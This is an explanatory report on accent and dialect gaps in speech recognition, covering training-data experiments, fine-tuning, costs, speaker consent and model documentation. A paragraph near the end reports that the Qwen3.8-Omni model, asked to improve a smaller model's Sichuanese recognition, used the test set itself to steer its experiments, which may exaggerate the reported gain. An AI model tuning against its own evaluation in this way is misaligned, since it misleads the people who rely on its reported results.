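$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $P$ is the probability the model gives to each word $x_i$ based on the words before it, and $N$ is the number of words. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers, partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words. Their sentences should therefore have been slightly easier to transcribe.

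Finally, the researchers found 206 pairs of identical phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", each pair spoken by a Black person and a white person of the same gender and about the same age. The average WER across the five systems was 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. The wording was the same, so the difference had to come from the sound. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the likely cause was too little audio from Black speakers in the training data.

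That last step is an inference, because they had no access to the training data. Comparing identical phrases also doesn't rule out differences in recording or region as causes. All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States, and the Black sample included the Princeville tapes. Tape can't explain the whole gap, though, because the Washington, DC interviews were digital and their median error rate was 31%, compared with 18% and 15% at the two Californian sites.

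#### The part grammar plays

A comparison of identical phrases, like a test in which everyone reads the same sentences, leaves out most dialect grammar, but grammar does matter. GPT-2's perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor", which is regular in African American English, and 67 for "he's a pastor". In *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2020), Martin and Tang studied another feature, the "be" that marks a habitual action. Two recognisers made more errors on this "be" and the words around it than on other uses of "be", according to the summary in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026).

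Mojarad and Tang tested five recognisers on 10,036 utterances from CORAAL. They compared a pronunciation feature, "tes'" for "test", with a grammatical one, leaving out "is" or "are" as in "she happy". The missing verb raised the utterance's WER more, while the shortened word mostly affected only the recognition of that word.

This is compatible with the 2020 diagnosis. In the 150 snippets that a linguist annotated for Koenecke and colleagues, pronunciation features were seven times as common as grammatical ones. Grammatical features could therefore cause more errors per occurrence but fewer in total.

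#### The gap in newer systems

Ginjala and colleagues looked for the same gap in nine open models, using Fair-Speech, a collection of voice commands from 593 people in the United States. Black speakers had the highest WER of any ethnic group in all nine. With the larger Qwen3-ASR model, their WER was 8.5%, compared with 2.8% for white speakers. Whisper large-v3 had a much smaller gap (10.3% against 9.4%), which could be due to chance.

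The study describes Fair-Speech as identical sentences that everyone read aloud, but Veliche and colleagues (2024), who created the collection, explain in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* that people made up their own commands in response to broad prompts. The wording therefore varies between speakers, so Fair-Speech can't serve as a large version of the identical-phrase check. The study's results show that a large gap persists in most of these models, but they don't show whether it comes from the sound.

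More training data overall has not reliably helped with other accents either. *Connecting the Dots* tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. The gap between the standard accent and the minority accent recognised worst shrank significantly over time on only two of the eight. This could be because the new data contained little speech in those minority accents, but the recognisers differ in much more than their data.

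### Training with and without the data

The best evidence that missing data causes errors comes from training the same model twice and changing only the data. Keren and colleagues did this with the largest version of Omnilingual ASR. They trained one copy on all the collections in the experiment and the other on all except the recordings made for the project (the Omnilingual ASR Corpus and the set from Mozilla's fund). They then tested both on clips from those recordings that neither copy had been trained on.

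| Languages | CER without the new recordings | CER with them |
|---|---|---|
| New languages | 47.0% | 22.6% |
| 13 languages already in other collections | 39.5% | 11.5% |

Missing data clearly caused many of the errors in the new languages. More surprisingly, the new recordings also removed 71% of the errors in the other 13 languages, which an inventory that counted only languages would have listed as covered. Keren and colleagues attribute this to the kind of speech, because the older collections are mostly clean readings, with little free or noisy speech.

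The new recordings also increased the amount of training data, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the kind of speech from the effect of the amount. Since the training and test clips came from the same project, the model may have learned the project's transcription conventions as well as its speakers' way of talking.

In another experiment, the team left one collection at a time out of a smaller model's training data and tested the model on that collection. They also trained a model only on MMS-lab's mostly religious recordings, which include every language in the three tests.

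| Test | CER, all collections | CER, without the tested collection | CER, MMS-lab only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual LibriSpeech | 3.3% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| FLEURS | 12.0% | 21.0% | 35.7% |
| Common Voice | 19.6% | 33.5% | 43.4% |

The model trained only on MMS-lab made two to three times as many errors as the one trained on all the data, even though its training data included every language. Some of the difference must come from training on fewer hours of speech. But a developer who finds a high error rate in a language with plenty of data should check what kind of speech that data contains.

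#### Changing the mix of speakers and accents

These experiments removed whole collections, so they don't show what happens when a single accent is missing. Yong, Pratap and colleagues trained recognisers on small, controlled sets of speech and tested them on accents missing from those sets (*Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, 2025). With five hours of American English, using 15 speakers instead of five lowered the character error rate (CER) on foreign accents from 17.3% to 15.7%. With two and a half hours of Mandarin, it fell from 60.3% to 39.9%.

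More speech from the same person didn't help with new accents. As the researchers increased one American's recordings to up to 40 hours, errors on American speech kept falling, but the CER on foreign accents stayed at about 20%. Replacing up to four of 20 American speakers with people from Ireland, Britain, Canada or New Zealand made little difference either.

An accent gap may therefore come partly from having too few speakers overall, whatever their accents. However, the test did not include the accents that were added. Even if adding an Irish speaker does nothing for Korean-accented English, adding Korean speakers might still help.

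Dialects with equal hours of training data can still have different error rates, which the number of hours alone can't explain. Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, trained 12 recognisers of Irish, which has three major dialects and no single spoken standard. They started with balanced training sets, then varied the amount of speech from particular dialects. Even with balanced data, Ulster Irish had the highest error rates and Munster Irish the lowest. The results also showed a close relationship between the Munster and Connacht dialects, so training data from each may help the other more than it helps Ulster.

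Evidence from larger models is less clear. *GigaSpeech 3* (2026) reports an average WER of 23.9% for separate models of five Arabic dialects and 25.5% for one model of all five. But the models also differ in other ways, including vocabulary and data sampling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dialect mix. There seems to be no published experiment that changes only one accent's share of the training data in a large current model.

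### What successful fine-tuning proves

Few people can afford to train a large model twice, so many people fine-tune it on the variety and check whether its error rate falls. It often falls a lot. *TRIDENT* (2025) cites work on Jamaican Patois in which Whisper large had a WER of 89% and a fine-tuned Whisper medium had 30%.

Such a result shows that the model can learn the variety, which means the recordings contain enough information to recognise the words and the transcripts are consistent enough to learn from. But the result doesn't prove that a lack of Patois in the training data caused the original errors, because fine-tuning also teaches the model about the microphones, the topics and the transcribers' spelling.

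Li and colleagues show that the improvement can be misleading. Fine-tuning Whisper on the African American interviews lowered its average WER from 34.4% to 27.2% on test clips from the same collection, but raised its WER on the Princeville documentary from 29.3% to 82.1%. The fine-tuning data included Princeville interviews, so a model that had simply learned the dialect should have improved on the documentary too. The researchers left the audio encoder unchanged, so the gain on the interviews came from the decoder, which generates the text.

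A tester who fine-tunes a model on dialect speech could, as a control, fine-tune a second copy on the same number of hours of standard speech, recorded and transcribed in the same way. If errors on the dialect fell by as much in both copies, the model was probably missing something other than the dialect. Both copies should also transcribe dialect recordings from another source.

A partial improvement is equally hard to interpret. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on Black speech reduced the gap between Black and white tutors but did not remove it. The remaining gap might have another cause, or the model might have needed more data.

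### A worked example

Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 40% on a dialect and 10% on the standard variety. A tester works through the checks in order and keeps each correction in place for later checks. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Dialect | Standard | Gap in points | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 40% | 10% | 30 | – |
| Correct the references | 37% | 9% | 28 | 2 |
| Accept several spellings | 31% | 8% | 23 | 5 |
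| Set the language by hand | 26% | 8% | 18 | 5 |
| Match the sound quality | 22% | 8% | 14 | 4 |
| Match speed and length of turns | 20% | 8% | 12 | 2 |
| Have both groups say the same sentences | 13% | 5% | 8 | 4 |
| Retrain with more dialect speech | 8% | 5% | 3 | 5 |

The first two corrections remove seven points that were not recognition errors. Retraining removes five more, and three remain unexplained. These results do not establish that missing speech caused only a sixth of the gap.

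But the reduction from each step depends on the order. A model trained on more of the dialect would also identify its language more reliably and recognize more of its words. If the tester had retrained the model first, the gap might have shrunk by 14 points, and setting the language afterwards might have removed only one more. In the opposite order, setting the language removes five points and retraining then removes ten. The total is 15 either way, but four of those points come from errors that either step could fix, so they count toward whichever step comes first.

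Two problems can also make each other worse. When Ginjala and colleagues added the same noise to every clip, the larger Qwen3-ASR model's WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% on Indian-accented English but fell from 4.6% to 3.9% on Canadian English. The gap between the accents grew from 3.2 to 7.4 points, and the additional 4.2 points come from the combination of noise and accent. Either cleaner recordings or more accented training speech might remove them. Sometimes the effects of two causes simply add together, as Mojarad and Tang found for the shortened words and missing verbs, though their data could not rule out a moderate interaction.

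The tester can deal with this by reporting a range for each cause, from its effect when corrected first to its effect when corrected last. In the example, missing speech would account for 5 to 14 of the 30 points.

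## Closing a gap with new recordings, fine-tuning or a few examples

If a gap is partly due to speech missing from the training data, a developer can train the model on more speech of that kind. Awobade and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-Omni, a speech-text model that did not support Hausa, Igbo or Yoruba. They fine-tuned it on about 280 hours of speech in each language from NaijaVoices, a Nigerian collection of 1,800 hours from more than 5,000 speakers.

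They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's existing numbers alone and trains a small correction to them. Each layer of the model multiplies its input by a large grid of numbers, *W*. LoRA replaces *W* with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where *B* is a tall, thin grid with *r* columns and *A* is a short, wide one with *r* rows. Suppose *W* is 4,000 by 4,000, which makes 16 million numbers. With *r* = 8, as in this experiment, *B* and *A* have only 64,000 numbers between them, and training changes nothing else. The researchers set α to 32, which multiplies the correction by four. Training so few numbers takes much less memory, and four Nvidia 3090s, graphics cards sold mainly for gaming, were enough for a model of about 10 billion parameters.

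The table gives the WER on test clips from NaijaVoices.

| Language | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 126.8% | 50.5% | 60% |
| Igbo | 198.7% | 42.4% | 79% |
| Yoruba | 120.8% | 71.3% | 41% |

In Hausa, the model's errors fell from about 127 per 100 spoken words to 51, a relative drop of 60%. Awobade and colleagues report a relative drop of up to 54%, which doesn't match the result for any of the three languages or their average.

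Relative falls in WER also overstate the improvement when the starting WER is above 100%. A model that wrote nothing would score 100%, so 99 points of the 156-point fall in Igbo only brought the model to the score of an empty transcript. After fine-tuning, it still made seven errors for every ten words of Yoruba. Meta's older MMS did better in Yoruba (44.1%) and Hausa (39.4%), but not in Igbo (48.8%). The test clips also come from the same collection as the training data, so the improvement might be smaller on recordings from elsewhere.

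### What fine-tuning does to other languages

Awobade and colleagues report scores for the three new languages only, so the effect on the model's other languages is unknown. The model could have become much worse at them, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *MEUSLI* (2026) describes a recogniser of 28 languages that was fine-tuned to recognise Ukrainian. Its WER rose from 4.1% to 90.3% in Spanish and from 8.7% to 100.6% in Polish, and it began writing Ukrainian when people spoke other languages. In *Adapting Where It Matters* (2026), fine-tuning a whole model on Kinyarwanda raised its WER in English from 11.1% to 105.5%.

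The usual way to preserve accuracy in the old languages is to mix some of their data into the new training data. In the Ukrainian experiment, 1,000 samples per old language restored nearly all of the accuracy lost in those languages. The Ukrainian WER was only slightly higher, at 17.6% compared with 16.3% without the old samples.

LoRA reduces forgetting but doesn't prevent it, according to *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026). The same study includes tests of training only part of a model on Lelepa, a language of Vanuatu. Training only the decoder, which writes the text, gave a WER of 18.3% in English but a CER of 34.7% in Lelepa. Training only the audio encoder lowered the Lelepa CER to 29.9% but raised the English WER to 31.3%.

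A developer can also keep each correction separate and load it only for the language it belongs to. MMS does this with a small set of extra layers for each language. This is safe if the user chooses the language from a menu. It is harder for accents, because software would have to recognise the accent first, and language identifiers are already less accurate on accented speech.

Forgetting can also happen within a language. *WaxalNet* (2026) tests recognisers on spontaneous speech in 19 African languages. Fine-tuning the smallest Omnilingual ASR model of its type on this speech raised its average WER on read sentences in six languages from 36.7% to 42.0%. Earlier experiments showed that models trained on read speech do badly on spontaneous speech, so a developer who wants a model to handle both kinds should include both in the training data.

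### Ten examples instead of more training

One version of Omnilingual ASR can transcribe a new language without fine-tuning. The user gives it a few recordings with their transcripts, followed by the recording to transcribe. Keren and colleagues trained the model in the same way, giving it several recordings with transcripts from one language and then another recording to transcribe. Because they did this in a very large number of languages, the model learned to use examples in general.

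They tested it on the 32 languages they had left out of the transcribed training data. The average CER was 31.0% for the same type of model without examples, 17.6% with five examples and 14.4% with ten. With examples, the model correctly wrote the German phrase "was kommt als nächstes", which it had earlier spelled by sound. Examples seem to help most with spelling and script, which a model can't work out from the sound alone.

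An average of 14.4% still misses the 10% threshold that Keren and colleagues use elsewhere. Results would probably be worse for a language that is also missing from the untranscribed speech used to train the encoder.

The choice of examples makes some difference. In a second experiment, with another 32 languages and five examples, choosing sentences close in meaning to the test recording lowered the error rate on MMS-lab from 17.9% to 15.9%. When the researchers used the test recording itself, with its correct transcript, for all five examples, the error rate fell only to 11.6%, although copying the transcript would have given zero. This means that even perfect examples don't fully override what the model learned in training.

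#### When a small fine-tuned model does better

With a few hours of transcribed speech, fine-tuning a small model can be the better choice. Keren and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each of 11 languages, using 5 to 10 hours of speech per language. The smallest models, with 300 million parameters, took about an hour on 32 graphics processors. Here are the CERs for six of the languages.

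| Language | Hours | Small general model | Small model, fine-tuned | Large general model (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahlon (Togo) | 7.2 | 44.3% | 18.8% | 24.3% |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | 6.5 | 23.7% | 16.4% | 26.8% |
| Eloyi (Nigeria) | 7.6 | 33.5% | 32.5% | 38.9% |
| Upper Sorbian | 9.1 | 10.4% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| Luxembourgish | 8.5 | 19.7% | 9.9% | 6.1% |
| Võro (Estonia) | 9.5 | 16.7% | 7.2% | 4.0% |

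Fine-tuning improved the small model in all 11 languages. It then beat the large model in six of them, including the three that the large model handled worst. Eleven languages are too few for a firm rule, but a poor score from the large model is a good reason to try fine-tuning a small one, which also runs on much cheaper hardware.

The general models had apparently already trained on these hours. If so, the improvement came from concentrating on one language and required no new recordings.

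*WaxalNet* directly compares the two methods on African languages that Omnilingual ASR already supports. Neither giving the 7B model ten examples nor fine-tuning on related languages worked as well as fine-tuning on the language itself.

### Learning from existing models

Many languages have far more recordings than transcripts. In *Sometin Beta Pass Notin* (Pidgin for "something is better than nothing"), Ogun (2026) used existing recognisers to supply the missing transcripts for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian English. The idea is that a good recogniser can be trained on the output of several average ones.

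The teachers were open models that each handled a single language. Ogun collected about 10,000 hours of radio, podcasts and other audio, and had the teachers transcribe all of it except the English audio. A simple language model, built by counting short sequences of words in written text, helped each teacher choose plausible wording. Ogun trained one multilingual model on these machine-made transcripts and about 4,700 hours of speech transcribed by people, more than half of it in standard English. In each of two further rounds, the new model transcribed the audio again, and Ogun discarded doubtful transcripts and trained the model further.

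| Language | Teacher | Teacher with language model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 25.3% | – | 19.4% |
| Hausa | 31.0% | 26.3% | 24.4% |
| Igbo | 38.7% | 34.2% | 33.9% |
| Yoruba | 55.6% | 43.8% | 39.9% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 32.4% | 20.1% | 12.9% |

The average WER fell from 36.6% to 26.1%, a relative fall of 29%, but most of that improvement doesn't require a new model. Over the four languages other than English, the teachers averaged 39.4%, the teachers with language models 31.1% and the new model 27.8%, so adding language models to the teachers gives over two thirds of the improvement. Ogun puts the new model's relative advantage over the teachers with language models at 16%, but that figure compares an average of four languages with an average of five. On the same four languages, the advantage is 11%.

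Pidgin improved the most, although it had only 5.4 hours of human transcripts, perhaps because it resembles English and because Ogun made its spelling more consistent (for example, by changing "they" and "de" to "dey" where they were spellings of that word). Igbo improved the least, despite 1,900 hours of machine-transcribed audio. Ogun found that speakers in the Igbo recordings often switched into English or Pidgin, which may have made the Igbo teacher model's transcripts less accurate.

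The method only works for languages that already have a usable recogniser. It also passes on the teacher models' mistakes, and the confidence filter may remove the least standard speech, as such filters probably do elsewhere.

### Synthetic speech

A developer can also generate both the text and the speech. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025), a language model writes sentences and a speech generator reads them aloud, for less than 1% of the cost of recording people. The recording cost is based on NaijaVoices, whose creators put its true cost at more than $600,000, or roughly $345 per hour of Hausa. At that price, recording 280 hours, the amount Awobade and colleagues used for one language, would cost about $97,000, while generating the same amount would cost less than $1,000.

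Synthetic speech does bring a saving, but it adds least for the varieties with the fewest real recordings, because the speech generator has to learn the variety from recordings too. For many of OmniVoice's languages, Zhu and colleagues had only about ten hours of recordings. Generators also tend to fail to produce the accent requested, as the tests of South Asian accents showed.

Generated speech is also hard to check. Developers usually run a recogniser over it and count the errors. OmniVoice seemed to do badly in Cantonese when Zhu and colleagues checked it with Whisper, but another recogniser had an error rate of only 2.3% on the same speech, which showed that Whisper had caused the errors. For a language with no good recogniser, only human listeners could check the speech. People also need to check the sentences, since a language model may write a dialect badly or drift into the standard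 language.

Synthetic speech is more promising as a supplement, because it could supply names, places and medical terms that the real recordings lack. The Hausa teacher model in Ogun's study appears, from its name, to have been trained on 579 hours of recordings and 993 hours of synthetic speech, but it isn't clear from the results how much the synthetic speech helped.

### What each remedy costs

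The table uses a price of $345 an hour for new recordings and excludes computing costs. The actual price will vary widely between countries and projects.

| Remedy | Speech needed | Recording cost | Measured result | Harm to other varieties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples | A few minutes | Under $50 | CER from 31.0% to 14.4%, 32 new languages | None, as the model doesn't change |
| Fine-tuning a small model | 5–10 hours | $1,700–$3,500 | CER from 44.3% to 18.8% in Ahlon, but only 33.5% to 32.5% in Eloyi | None if used for that language only |
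| Fine-tuning a large model | 280 hours | $97,000 | WER from 198.7% to 42.4% in Igbo | Possibly severe without old data |
| Learning from existing models | Thousands of untranscribed hours | None | WER from 36.6% to 26.1%, five Nigerian varieties | Not measured |
| Synthetic speech | Enough to train a generator | Under $3.50 per generated hour | No comparable figure | Not measured |

The results come from different languages and tests, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. But a team with a few hours of transcribed speech should try giving a model a few examples and fine-tuning a small model before paying for hundreds of hours of new recordings, since either may be good enough and both take days at most.

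### Will larger general models close the gaps anyway?

Paying for recordings of one accent or language may be a waste if general models improve fast enough. The best evidence for this comes from the same NaijaVoices clips that Awobade and colleagues used to test their fine-tuned model.

| Language | Qwen2.5-Omni, fine-tuned | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Sahara v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 50.5% | 52.2% | 29.1% | 16.7% |
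| Igbo | 42.4% | 87.3% | 49.6% | 15.3% |
| Yoruba | 71.3% | 78.5% | 36.0% | 14.7% |

A team that had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni for Hausa and Yoruba would have got better results by waiting for the next Gemini. The last column, however, supports the view that only targeted recording will close the gaps. Sahara, which Intron built for African speech, made less than 60% as many errors as Gemini 3 Flash in Hausa and less than half as many in the other two languages. But Intron employs some of AfriVox's authors, and it may have trained Sahara on the public part of NaijaVoices.

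Gemini's improvement is also ambiguous evidence that larger models do better, because Google may have made the model larger, trained it on more Nigerian speech, or both. If new Nigerian recordings caused the improvement, that supports collecting recordings to fill specific gaps.

Keren and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they fine-tuned encoders of different sizes on the same transcribed data. Going from 300 million to 7 billion parameters lowered the average CER on MMS-lab's clean readings from 7.3% to 3.1%, a relative fall of 58%. On the freer speech of the Omnilingual ASR Corpus, it lowered the average from 26.4% to 20.8%, a relative fall of 21%. In the experiment described in the previous section, adding new recordings to the training data removed 71% of the errors in 13 languages that the model had already learned from other collections. The evidence therefore supports recording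 more conversational speech for languages that have little of it.

It is still unclear how much extra speech a general model needs to handle a new accent of English. The model has already learned from an enormous amount of English, so it might need very little or none. Whisper's results suggest otherwise, because making the model 40 times larger hardly reduced its errors on one accented set, but those results are from 2022.

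An experiment with four models could show whether larger models still need Nigerian recordings. A developer would train a small and a large model with 500 hours of Nigerian English, and another of each size with 500 hours of other English. All four would then transcribe Nigerian speakers recorded by a different organisation. Suppose the Nigerian recordings cut the small model's word error rate from 20% to 12%. If they cut the large model's rate only from 9% to 8%, and its rate for speakers of standard English was also about 8%, a larger model would be enough without them. If they cut the large model's rate from 18% to 10%, they would help it as much as the small one, and waiting for larger models would leave Nigerian speakers with less accurate transcripts.

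Large developers don't seem to rely on size alone. Google is funding Project Vaani, which aims to collect more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district in India, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026). James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, said the work showed the need to record dialects within languages.

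### Finding speakers and paying them

Most of the missing speech is not available to download, so someone has to ask people for it. *Collecting voice data for low-resource languages* is a practical guide from CLEAR Global, an organisation that helps people get information in their own languages. *3.1 Designing your project* describes CLEAR Global's first collection, in Hausa, Kanuri and Shuwa Arabic. Volunteer linguists from northeast Nigeria took part, and the team had 13 months to collect 50 to 100 hours per language for speech recognition.

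A lack of text limited the recordings. The team found only about 1,500 usable sentences in Shuwa Arabic for people to read aloud, so linguists wrote more, and up to three people read each sentence. Meta avoided the shortage by asking speakers questions instead of giving them text to read. It supplied more than 1,500 prompts, far more than anyone needed for an hour of speech, so that speakers could skip those they disliked. One person began by imagining life as a bird and went on to describe how local birds build their nests.

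Contributors to CLEAR Global's platform earn points toward certificates and, above certain thresholds, money (CLEAR Global's *6.6 Recognition*). The guide also recommends giving contributors mobile data, since recording can use a lot of it. Leaderboards show who has done the most. Rewarding volume can lead a few keen people to record a large share of the hours, and extra hours from the same voices add much less than new speakers. Limiting paid hours per person would help.

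*Howard University and Google Research Enhance A.I. Speech Recognition*, published in The Dig at Howard University, reports that the two institutions collected 600 hours of African American English from speakers in 32 states. The team held events in several cities, where local Black panelists discussed technology and culture and people could ask about privacy. Interested attendees then signed up for three weeks of recording. The team found that many Black users change how they speak when they talk to a voice assistant. A company that only saved its users' commands would therefore collect little African American English, even from people who speak it.

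### Checking the recordings

CLEAR Global had only a few hundred contributors, so it used them as reviewers too. Contributors could check their own recordings before submitting them. Anyone who had recorded at least an hour, with at least 80% approved, could rate other people's recordings. Ratings from the lead linguist for each language counted for more.

Strict rules for recording can make the data less useful. CLEAR Global's *5.1 Guidelines for recording* advises people to find a quiet place, speak clearly and record again if they hesitate. This suits a collection of read sentences, but users hesitate, so a model also needs to learn from hesitations. Meta's transcribers kept hesitations and marked them with a tag, but its reviewers treated a crowing rooster as a critical fault, even though many future users will have roosters nearby.

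Meta's reviewers inspected at least a few files in every language and examined 279 languages in depth. The most common critical fault in the transcripts was text that did not match the recording, usually because someone had paired the wrong files. This is easy to fix early, but if nobody notices, the model trains on hours of speech paired with the wrong text.

### Consent and control

Contributors to CLEAR Global's platform agree to general terms when they register, then to a separate form that explains how the organisation will use their voice data and how to withdraw (CLEAR Global's *7.3 Informed consent*). They can ask for their data to be deleted at any time. CLEAR Global then notifies people who have downloaded the affected data (CLEAR Global's *7.4 Downloading data for publishing*). But deleting a file doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it, and a consent form should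 explain this.

Projects also differ in who may use the recordings.

| Collection | Who sets the terms | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | Mozilla, under an open licence | Anyone, for any purpose |
| CLEAR Global | CLEAR Global | Non-commercial users who accept its terms |
| African American English | Howard University | At first, historically Black colleges and universities; also Google, for its products |
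| Mozilla Data Collective | Whoever created the data | Anyone who meets those terms, sometimes for a fee |

The Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction* presents the Data Collective as an option for communities that don't want Common Voice's full openness. Masakhane, a network for research on African languages, offers templates for consent forms, licences and governance.

Restricting use disadvantages speakers as well as companies. Under a non-commercial licence, the makers of the most popular voice assistants can't train on the recordings, so their assistants may continue to misunderstand the people who were recorded. Howard's arrangement avoids this by letting one company use the recordings, but that company's competitors can't use them.

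The coalition that the Gates Foundation announced in September 2026 will face the same conflict. Its 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, aim to reach more than 3 billion people in five years by coordinating existing work. A secretariat will track what each partner has promised. At the launch, the partners had not settled how to govern the coalition, so it was unclear how much say speakers would have. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic acknowledged that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular".

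#### Whether to take part at all

Some people argue that individual consent isn't enough and that a community should decide whether developers may use its speech. The strongest reason is that a recogniser affects people who never contributed. If 500 speakers of a small language agree to record it, the finished model can transcribe everyone else who speaks it, including those who refused. Keren and colleagues acknowledge that others could use such a system for surveillance or unwanted moderation. The 500 who agree can therefore take away some protection that the other speakers had while software couldn't transcribe their language.

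Ownership is another reason. Outside institutions have often taken language data without returning much to the people who supplied it. Payment partly addresses this, but Keren and colleagues note that it may put pressure on people who need the money. Developers have trained many AI tools on language data scraped from the internet. According to ABC News, the Mozilla Data Collective wants communities to share their data on their own terms instead of having it scraped without their explicit consent.

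Staying out also has drawbacks. Speakers go without dictation, subtitles and searchable archives, and younger people may turn to a larger language that has these tools. Health workers in Nigeria already use Omnilingual ASR to transcribe Hausa in community clinics. A veto would also need someone to exercise it. A small language may have a council or cultural institute that most speakers accept, but tens of millions of people speak Hausa, and no single body can decide for all of them. Howard University is a plausible steward for its recordings, but speakers of African American English did not elect it.

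A collective veto therefore seems most workable for small communities with an institution of their own. In larger communities, developers can at least consult several groups of speakers, let individuals refuse, and write limits on surveillance into the licence. The decision has to be made before training begins, because a community that later changes its mind can withdraw its recordings but not the copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

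## Publishing what a model covers, and checking the claim from outside

Speakers of a minority variety need to know how well a model handles it before they rely on the model or record more speech for it. Developers have most of that information but often publish only a list of languages and an average error rate. Researchers have designed forms for publishing the rest, and outside tests can supply some of what developers leave out.

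### Forms for documenting data and models

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed an early format for documenting language datasets in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018). A data statement gives a standard code for the language variety and a description in words, such as "English as spoken in Palo Alto, California". It also gives the number of speakers, their ages, genders and native languages, and whether they spoke from a script. The format doesn't require a record of how much each person recorded.

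*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2018) has a longer list of questions for datasets of any kind, including who paid for the data and how people collected and cleaned it. One question is which groups of people the dataset identifies and how large each group is. Its examples are age and gender, so someone could answer it fully without mentioning accent. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues wrote their 2023 version for speech to fill this gap, adding questions about languages, dialects, accents and speech impairments.

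These forms describe data, but *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) proposes a form for describing the finished model, including test results broken down by group and by combinations of groups, such as women with a particular accent. This form is more useful for choosing a model, because hours of training data only roughly predict accuracy.

Many dataset descriptions and model cards are incomplete. *Navigating Dataset Documentation in AI* (2024) examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had something in every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. A similar study of about 32,000 model cards found that the sections on limitations and evaluation were among the least often completed. Both studies checked only whether a section had any content, so they don't show how many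 descriptions of speech data include accents. That share is probably lower than these figures, because the standard sections don't ask for accents.

### Reading one list line by line

The table of supported languages in the Qwen team's report on *Qwen3.8-Omni* gives a total of 113 varieties of speech input, made up of 74 languages and 39 Chinese dialects.

As with Qwen3-ASR's list, the total depends heavily on how the team divided Chinese. Cantonese appears once as a language and twice among the dialects, as Guangdong Cantonese and Hong Kong Cantonese. Nine provinces are listed separately from their capitals, such as Hubei and Wuhan, so one speaker could belong under both. English, Arabic and Spanish have one entry each, so someone from Glasgow, Lagos or Casablanca can't tell from the list whether the team considered their speech.

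The list of languages is the same as in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, which describes the previous model. The newer table's caption also names "Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Plus", while the report is about Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. The team may have carried the table over. That would be harmless if the team had retested every entry, but the published results don't cover all of them.

#### What the training data reveals

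The encoder's training data covers "more than 20" languages, and languages other than Chinese and English make up 30% of it. If the actual number is below 30, at least 45 of the 74 supported languages had no speech in this data. At least 19 languages make up that 30%, so they average at most 1.6% of the data each.

The description doesn't support firmer conclusions. It doesn't name the other languages or specify whether the shares are of hours or recordings. The Chinese share may or may not include the 39 dialects, and later training stages may have added some of the missing languages.

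#### What the test results reveal

The team tested transcription on 60 languages from FLEURS. Comparing these languages with the supported list gives four groups. The table assumes that the test's "Norwegian" is Bokmål, the more common written form, which leaves Nynorsk untested.

| | In the test | Not in the test |
|---|---|---|
| On the supported list | 59 languages, including Hindi and Swahili | 15 languages, including Tamil, Telugu and Serbian |
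| Not on the list | Gujarati | Yoruba, Amharic and thousands of others |

FLEURS has recordings in ten of the 15 untested languages, so the team could have tested those without recording anyone. The model may well handle Gujarati too, but the list leaves it out, so a Gujarati speaker who checked would conclude that the model doesn't support it.

The only transcription result for the 60 languages is an average WER of 9.3%. If 57 of them averaged 6%, the other three could average 72% and the overall average would still be 9.3%.

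A comparison with the earlier report shows why the separate results matter. The earlier report gives Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus an average error rate of 6.55% on 60 FLEURS languages, while the newer one gives the same model 7.2%. The two sets of languages are the same except that Tamil appears only in the older one, and Kazakh and Tajik only in the newer one. For this change to explain the higher average, the new languages would need error rates about 39 points higher in total than those they replaced. Otherwise, the team must have run or scored the test differently. Publishing all sixty scores would show which explanation is right and would take half a page.

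There is even less evidence for the 39 Chinese dialects. The earlier report includes KeSpeech, a dataset of speech in Mandarin and eight of its regional forms, on which Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus had an error rate of 3.46% and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 23.67%. This result is strong, but it is a single average and doesn't cover Hakka, Southern Min or the speech of Wenzhou. The newer report doesn't include KeSpeech.

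The newer report does have a figure for Sichuanese, but for a different model. The Qwen team gave Qwen3.8-Omni 12 hours to improve an older, smaller model's recognition of the dialect. Qwen3.8-Omni chose a public test set, built 3,413 training examples and cut the smaller model's CER from 25.8% to 15.3%. The improvement may be exaggerated, because Qwen3.8-Omni used results from the same test set to guide its four rounds of experiments. Still, the exercise shows that a suitable Sichuanese test exists and is quick to run, so the team could have published Qwen3.8-Omni's own score on it.

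### What other developers publish

Few developers of leading models name the languages in their training data, according to *mSTEB* (Beyene, Verma and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on more than 100 spoken languages. The amount they publish also varies between models from the same company.

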